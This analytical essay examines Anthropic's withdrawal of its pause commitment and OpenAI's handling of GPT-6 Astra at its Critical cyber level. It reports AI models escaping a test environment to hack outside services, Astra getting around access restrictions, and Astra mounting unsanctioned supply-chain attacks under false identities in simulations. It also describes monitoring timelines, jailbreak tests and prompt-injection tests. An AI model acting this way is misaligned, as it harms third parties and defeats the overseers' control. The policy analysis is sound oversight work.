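The companies' levels did not match. The main critic of version 2.2 thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both already released, were about as likely as Opus 4 to be over Anthropic's threshold and had much weaker safeguards. If so, Anthropic's level gave Opus 4 users protections that users of two comparable models lacked.

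### Protection gained, and a standard lowered

All four cases were upgrade points, and any delay a developer accepted affected only the release. That alone doesn't support the critics, since defenders also hoped companies would be ready in time.

On misuse, the evidence mostly supports the defenders of graduated levels. Anthropic began hiring for ASL-3 long before it had a model that needed it, started preparing Opus 4's protections before test results showed they were needed, and turned them on while still unsure whether the model required them. The filters were imperfect, but they made it considerably harder to get sustained help with a biological weapon, and the person best placed to know says they would have been weaker without ASL-3. Other companies built similar filters, but it is harder to show that their own levels were the reason, because they were also watching Anthropic.

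The evidence on security is worse. The rule on insiders is the only requirement in these cases that a developer may have been unable to meet on time, and Anthropic narrowed it eight days before the launch. Habryka had predicted such a rewrite for a harder standard, protection against state-backed hackers, so the episode is consistent with his prediction but doesn't quite confirm it.

The answer depends mostly on when Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, and on the state of its security that day. Version 2.2 of its policy committed the company to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could have checked the date but not the state of security, because the review did not cover whether the safeguards were good enough.

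## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause before reaching the higher levels?

Anthropic dropped the commitment because its leaders expected models to reach the higher levels soon, saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then, and did not want to stop while rivals continued. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

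By Anthropic's assessment, none of its models had crossed the thresholds above ASL-3 when it rewrote the commitment. The pause therefore never began, as in the earlier example of a developer that needs ten years to invent a safeguard and changes its rule a month before its model reaches the threshold.

### Security that Anthropic could not build in time

Anthropic had never written out the safeguards for its two thresholds above ASL-3, one for helping a state to develop weapons and the other for dramatically speeding up AI progress. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally understood the safeguards to include protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps preventing those hackers from jailbreaking the models. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within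 two years.

Karnofsky could think of only two ways for Anthropic to be ready by then. It could pause development, potentially for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings. He did not think either would be a good idea.

To show how hard the problem was, Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute that grades the security of model weights on a scale ending at SL5. A developer at SL5 could stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND called this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. The example somewhat overstates Anthropic's immediate problem, because GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one grade lower. The case that ASL-4 was out of reach depends more on Karnofsky's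 judgement of the time available. Habryka, one of the company's harshest critics, had long thought the same.

A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that the US government already uses Claude to process classified information, so strong security must be possible. Another reader replied that the government's copy is probably reasonably secure, but that Anthropic also keeps the weights in many data centres that must be connected to the internet. Taking those offline would shut down the consumer product and, by this reader's guess, lose the company 99 percent of its income.

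### Why the thresholds did not bring governments in

Anthropic had hoped that test results showing a model had crossed a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It had also hoped that governments would be helping to build the safeguards by the time models reached the highest levels. In February 2026, it explained why this had not happened.

The test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

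At ASL-3, Anthropic could turn on filters while it was still unsure whether a model needed them. The same caution at the next level could have meant stopping for years, on evidence that most people outside the company would not have found convincing.

Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction in the US federal government. Critics replied that the company was partly responsible. I.M.J. McInnis argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly disparaged the idea of pausing for years, and that he could help create the political will for a pause by calling it possible and desirable. GovAI also thought that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what the company's own argument implied was needed.

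Anthropic's last reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

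Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept its levels by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought that this would betray the purpose of the policy. There was a precedent in the May 2025 change to ASL-3, which excluded sophisticated insiders, and those compromised by a state, from the threats the security standard had to cover. A similar exclusion for the strongest state hackers would have turned ASL-4 into an upgrade point, where Anthropic would have announced that it met the standard and continued after a model crossed the threshold. Outsiders would have found that much harder to spot than an open withdrawal, so withdrawing openly counts in Anthropic's favour. But it also means that the company never had to show how close it could get to the original standard.

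### The pressure to say that a model was safe

If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would do the public little good, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

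Outsiders cannot easily check that denial, and Karnofsky was advising the company on these questions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, which was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy.

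That looks like a developer loosening a rule just before its model would have triggered it. In Anthropic's defence, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. Anthropic had also already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, and it released one for Opus 4.6 that day, so the public lost less than the rule change suggests.

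Karnofsky also thought the higher levels had stopped motivating staff to prepare. Staff had prepared for ASL-3 with urgency because the target was difficult but within reach. For ASL-4, they could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compared this to running five kilometres, where someone trying to beat a personal record will finish faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

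He says that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" when he helped develop these policies in 2023. His goals were to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these required an unbreakable promise, because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public standard.

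A reader pointed out that Karnofsky had written a paper on if-then commitments, in which companies would delay development if they needed to. He replied that the paper also suggested escape clauses, and that he had always expected the policies to work mainly through regulation. His earlier writing supports this, and even Habryka says that Karnofsky has been consistent. But Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it adopted its policy, so his hopes are poor evidence of what the company led people to expect.

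### Why he did not want to pause anyway

Karnofsky did not expect a pause by Anthropic to shock governments into acting, as some supporters of a pause argue it would if a leading company stopped. He thought that in the politics of early 2026 Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist, and that some companies not far behind would treat its pause as an opportunity to raise money and hire more easily. He also thought that the leader of a race is the most credible one to propose a draw, so falling behind would weaken Anthropic's case for a slowdown backed by regulation.

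He does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document describing circumstances that would call for one, and says he may publish a version of it. But he has very little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a rule in advance, because so much depends on the politics and on how convincing the evidence is at the time. Habryka, who thinks the ideal time to stop has probably already passed, urged him to publish the document.

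Anthropic could have waited until a model reached a higher threshold and then used its escape clause, which applied if rivals were reckless. Karnofsky thought this might have been defensible, but he feared other developers would learn that a company could scrap inconvenient commitments without alarming anyone. In the meantime, staff would also have had two incompatible plans, only one of which called for safeguards they could build.

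### What version 3.0 changed

Most of the changes in this table come from GovAI's comparison of the two policies.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No general commitment; some promises to delay that depend on what rivals do |
| Safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic, subject to an escape clause | Split into steps Anthropic will take whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry |
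| Levels above ASL-3 | Named but largely undefined | Removed; developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Security against states | Expected at the higher thresholds | An industry recommendation |
| AI research | Two thresholds, for automating an entry-level researcher and for dramatically speeding up progress | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Other dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons removed, sabotage by AI systems added |
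| Publications | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept |

A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. It covers released models and some that only staff can use. Anthropic can continue even if it concludes that AI companies together impose a high risk on the world. If it does so partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how it compares with its rivals and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

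The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. In the first version, the company planned to start "moonshot" security research projects and to keep central records of all its critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for signs of sabotage or theft. It also planned to build a system that finds jailbreaks better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

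Karnofsky believes staff will still work hard on such goals, because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic will invest too little in precautions. One early result supports Karnofsky's view. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it finished the jailbreak-finding system in October 2026, almost three months early, though it had been only moderately confident of reaching that goal. But the company chose the goal and judged the result itself. The work also resembles the filters at ASL-3, where the old policy had succeeded too, and security against states will be a harder test.

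### GovAI's verdict

GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published an assessment by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund. Their first reaction was rather negative, but their view became more positive after they studied the policy closely.

They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, such a release would have been embarrassing, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world. A Risk Report that admits the risk is unacceptable and then justifies a release anyway would not get the same reaction. But they worried less about this than others did, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

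They also worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They argued that Anthropic could have made more promises without giving up much, for example to set minimum staffing for its safety goals or to require board approval for every model above a certain capability. They complained, too, that the company would be "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact, and must bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

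They liked the attention to models that only staff can use, since these can be dangerous before release. They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. The company had not lowered any protection already in place.

Their main argument for the rewrite compares three options:

- Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused. By its own reasoning, it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
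- It could have kept the promise and relied on the escape clause. This would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund preferred this.

The third option only partly solves the problem with the second. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify continuing by arguing that its models add little danger, and it has the same reason to exaggerate. It now needs the board and the trust to agree, which helps to the extent that they are willing to refuse.

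### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the earlier versions had escape clauses. Karnofsky says people could still easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He says they also told him at various events that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. When he said that nobody could achieve that level of security, several people told him to defer to Anthropic's head of security.

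Besides these private conversations, he quotes a public exchange from 2023, in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the critic could not have read the policy, because the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been describing the text, which did state the conditions, and had not claimed that it would never change.

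Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages. When a user doubts the promise, the owner points to the privacy policy, then changes it a week later and shares the messages. The owner described the original policy accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Habryka's reading of the exchange is the more natural one, because the critic in 2023 had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause.

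Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thought Habryka had chosen a bad example but accepted the broader complaint. He said much of the original policy, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, including of himself. He supported the new policy as an improvement, but said reading the drafts had felt like mourning the first version.

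Thomas also revealed that many staff could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring, and version 2.2 still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release, so the promise was official policy until then, but outsiders had relied on it for about a year while Karnofsky was already pushing to remove it.

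People may have made decisions because of the commitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he disputed the point about regulation because he thought the commitments had been meant to show lawmakers that such rules could work.

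The old escape clause is a weaker defence than it first appears, because it depended on a careless rival, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross the thresholds first. He concludes that the company broke promises people had relied on, but thinks admitting it early was much better than breaking them quietly later.

Most of these critics did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. In his view, a company that paused only because of an old promise would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He still thought people should hold Anthropic accountable for making a promise it could not keep.

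### What the policy says about pausing now

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, but none of the revisions restored the commitment to pause. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This adds little, since any company is already free to pause.

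The policy does contain two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
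- **If every relevant competitor has strong safety measures**, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

The first promise is a conditional pause that a rival can end. Suppose Anthropic needs three years to build the safeguards and its nearest competitor is six months behind. The pause would last about six months at most. It might not begin at all, because a competitor that close would probably "soon" have such a model. The second promise does not bind Anthropic if even one of those competitors is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies.

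The other revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must give the unredacted reports to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance as before.

Amodei's position is close to the policy's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he now wants laws to limit the speed of development. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks the same month.

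### The threshold arrives

Anthropic changed the AI research threshold twice after February. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

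Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so the rate has doubled when a single year brings that much. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate.

The July revision excluded the case in which AI tools keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. AI is making a dramatic difference in that case, but Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed because the overall rate of progress has not doubled. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and said this had proved difficult to define.

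That revision took effect on 8 July. In November, METR published an outside review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to AP (2026), a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers mostly have to trust its account of how it reached them.

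On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

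This partly supports Karnofsky's argument that honesty is easier when it has less severe consequences. Critics feared that Anthropic would declare the threshold met too late, but it did so before it was sure that any existing model had crossed it. A company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose such things, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the early declaration.

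The old policy would probably have required much more. Anthropic had to show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, and an "uncertain" assessment of Mythos 5.2 would have been hard to reconcile with that. The next step would have been security against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause. The definition has changed since then, and the company might have used its escape clause, so it is uncertain whether the old rule, which Anthropic had dropped less than nine months earlier, would have stopped it.

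### Which predictions held up

The 2023 critics predicted the outcome correctly. By his own account, Habryka had said that Anthropic could not secure its models against state-backed hackers and would rewrite the standard before having to meet it, and that is what happened. By April 2026, his prediction market on a pause had fallen to about zero.

They were less accurate about how it would happen. Wasil feared that Anthropic would define ASL-4 with an empty document and carry on, and the broader complaint was that every threshold would become a cue to add safeguards and continue. Anthropic instead withdrew the requirement at the higher levels, without stopping or claiming to have the required safeguards in place. Chris Painter of METR saw a danger in losing the thresholds, because risk could now rise slowly without any single moment that causes alarm.

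Christiano expected the policy to create urgency about protective measures. It did so at ASL-3, but Karnofsky's description of ASL-4 suggests the urgency disappeared once staff thought the target was impossible to meet.

Hubinger's forecast failed at an earlier step. He had expected governments to turn the levels into law before companies reached the hardest ones. He now says this is extremely unlikely and that people should put less weight on his original argument.

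## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the top level?

OpenAI held up parts of GPT-6 Astra's training and its release for about four weeks, strengthened its safeguards, and then released it to the public. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause six months earlier, but OpenAI still had a rule requiring it to halt. Unlike the safeguards for the models that reached ASL-3 or High in 2025, Astra's were not ready when the company raised the alarm.

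### From July to September

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools.

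On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice.

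OpenAI probably delayed Astra's release, since a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plans to do so (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The delay was not necessarily 27 days, because OpenAI had never published a launch date and outsiders can't tell when Astra would have come out otherwise.

### Which halts the level required

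*Path to Astra* says that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. The post of 18 August gave the incident and the finding about Astra as joint reasons for slowing down, so a reader could easily credit the safety level with the whole pause.

The dates support this. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, they began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios also reports that an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

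| What OpenAI halted | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Straight after the incident, with work resuming piece by piece | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | The incident |
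| Work on Astra that fell short of the stricter security controls | From 7 August, with a significant amount still paused on 18 August | The possible Critical rating |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Unclear, probably both |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Unclear |
| Astra's release | Until 3 September | The possible Critical rating |

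OpenAI held back the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, while it set higher safety and security requirements for the systems involved. This delay is hard to classify because *Path to Astra* presents it as a longer version of the pause after the incident, but does so in a passage about the safeguards that a Critical model needs. It is also unclear whether the run had begun, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August and said in September that it had "restarted" it.

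Even so, reaching the level had some effect of its own. OpenAI's new rules required monitoring of any training or testing in which its strongest models used tools. The finding of 7 August extended that requirement to every use of Astra with tools, and put all work on Astra under the strictest security requirements. It also delayed the release.

The incident probably shortened the delay, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems when it made the finding. A developer that began that work on 7 August would have needed longer.

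### Did OpenAI declare the level early or late?

At least on the public evidence, OpenAI seems to have been quick to declare that a model had reached a safety level. Critics of these levels had expected developers to put off such declarations.

The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of widely used software, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. In both cases it used flaws that nobody had known about.

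The outside security firm Irregular, which tested Astra on real software and devices before release, was slightly less impressed. Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). But it completed none of the hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

One route to a Critical rating requires success against "many" well-defended systems. Astra had succeeded against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular's results were mixed, so Astra was arguably only High. OpenAI chose the stricter rating. More than three weeks before confirming it, the company had acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical.

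Later evidence supports that choice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

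The test had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also turned off the safeguards, so the result shows how much depends on them, but the test does not measure how well they work.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long Astra had these abilities before August. The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. If Astra crossed the threshold in early July, for example, OpenAI would have monitored fewer of its runs for about a month than it later thought necessary.

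### The safeguards inside OpenAI

A Critical model needs protection during development because it could do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI planned for the risk that someone would misuse Astra and the risk that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with little or no internet access, designed so that a breach at one point would not by itself open a way out. It encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted who could reach them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), new versions also had to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them as coding agents, and only a limited group could use them at first.

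Simple detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. On that timetable, a model could carry on for about an hour before anyone had to stop it.

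Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. OpenAI also said that the security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, but did not say how much it spent or how much time it lost.

### The safeguards for customers

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests even when a user disguised them. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

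The comparison probably overstates Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks was designed to defeat earlier models, although half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. An attacker can also try more than once. If five different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would work 36 percent of the time.

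OpenAI therefore added other layers of protection, including filters like those on its models rated High. Accounts that look risky get a version of Astra that refuses more. OpenAI also used AI systems to search for new jailbreaks, and one measured part of this search took 200,000 hours of chip time, or more than eight days on 1,000 chips. OpenAI then tried to block the new ways the search found to get help with attacks.

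OpenAI's tightest limit was on who could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities. At launch, it offered them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that required writing a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4 percent with the ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. Most users therefore got a much less dangerous model than the one OpenAI had rated Critical.

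According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security flaws. The monitoring could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra so that it could stop the model if the model did something the user had not authorised. But the monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it stops the model. It also cannot automatically stop some of the requests that other companies' software sends to Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

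### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards, but OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It paused the work that did not meet the new controls and continued the work that did, including some of Astra's training.

Whether this complied with the rule depends partly on when Astra reached the level. Astra received its formal rating on 1 September, when OpenAI already considered its safeguards sufficient. If Astra reached the level only then, the rule never required a halt, and everything OpenAI paused in August was a precaution. The framework required extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI only expected to become Critical, but the sentence about halting did not mention expectations.

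OpenAI behaved as though the level applied from 7 August, and Axios reported that day that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. If the level did apply then, OpenAI's obligations depended on whether it had "specified" those safeguards. It published a list of controls with the announcement and could argue that this met the condition at once. But the list was short and general, and on 18 August OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since the announcement defining stronger requirements and had only started to put them in place. A strict reader could conclude that the company lacked a Critical standard on 7 August and should have stopped all of Astra's development until it had one.

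The gap had been visible for more than a year. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety policies, pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. It also complained that the framework was not much of a commitment because it barely specified how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI had expected to close the gap in time, but its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

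OpenAI therefore settled the standard at about the same time as it was trying to meet it. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has published only a summary of that report because it thought some of the details would help attackers. This was reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards met a fixed standard or OpenAI changed the standard to fit them.

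### What outside tests say about the safeguards

Most of the published outside tests measured what Astra could do, and only a few provide evidence of how well OpenAI had restrained it. The security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material Astra would read while working, such as web pages, and checked whether it obeyed them. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a clear improvement, but the test covered only one kind of attack.

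The evidence on whether Astra would misbehave by itself is more troubling. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. Inspired by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models an extremely hard problem and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55 percent of cases, and Astra never did. But in another test, Astra tried to get around a warning or an access restriction 19 percent of the time, down from 64 percent for its predecessor.

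Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in these tests did not show that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. On 28 September, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will use. Astra did this in 29.2 percent of the simulations, creating false identities to get its code into imaginary open-source projects, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

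No real systems were at risk, and OpenAI's monitoring might have caught such an attack in actual use. But OpenAI had counted better behaviour as one of the safeguards that justified the release, and within a month an outside evaluator found that an important kind of misbehaviour had become more common. This is a good argument for letting outsiders thoroughly test a Critical model's behaviour before its developer decides the safeguards are sufficient.

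When OpenAI announced its new controls on 18 August, Forlini thought it was hard to tell whether they were adequate, because the company had not yet published a full technical account of what had gone wrong in the incident. OpenAI had published one by the time Astra came out.

### The case that the level worked

The simplest argument for the level is that a written rule existed, a model came close to triggering it, and the company slowed down before it was certain. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that "we are erring on the side of caution". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also thought the pause was a positive sign. She argued that such slowdowns were meant to give a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than to last a fixed period (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026).

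By that measure, OpenAI did fairly well. It delayed valuable work, protected the model better than any of its predecessors, and withheld the most dangerous functions from most customers. Developers had prepared the main safeguards for ASL-3 and High in advance, so no one had yet seen whether a company would wait for safeguards that were late. OpenAI waited for them before doing at least some of the work.

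A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that OpenAI's rule led it to pause. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, but the company no longer had a level that required it to halt. This is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI's incident was more serious, with models escaping from their test environment, and Anthropic may have had better safeguards to begin with.

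OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave if the company didn't pause. He thought the effort was legitimate, but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify that a model was aligned.

### The case that Critical became a condition for release

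The opposing argument starts from the model's public availability. OpenAI's highest level covered unprecedented dangers, yet anyone could use a restricted version of the model 27 days after the company warned that it might have reached that level. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

The work on Astra's successors is the critics' best evidence. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, intended for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It had set new safety and security requirements for the run, so the restart was not reckless. But OpenAI asked what protections it would need to continue, and reaching the top level did not lead it to ask publicly whether it should build a still more capable model.

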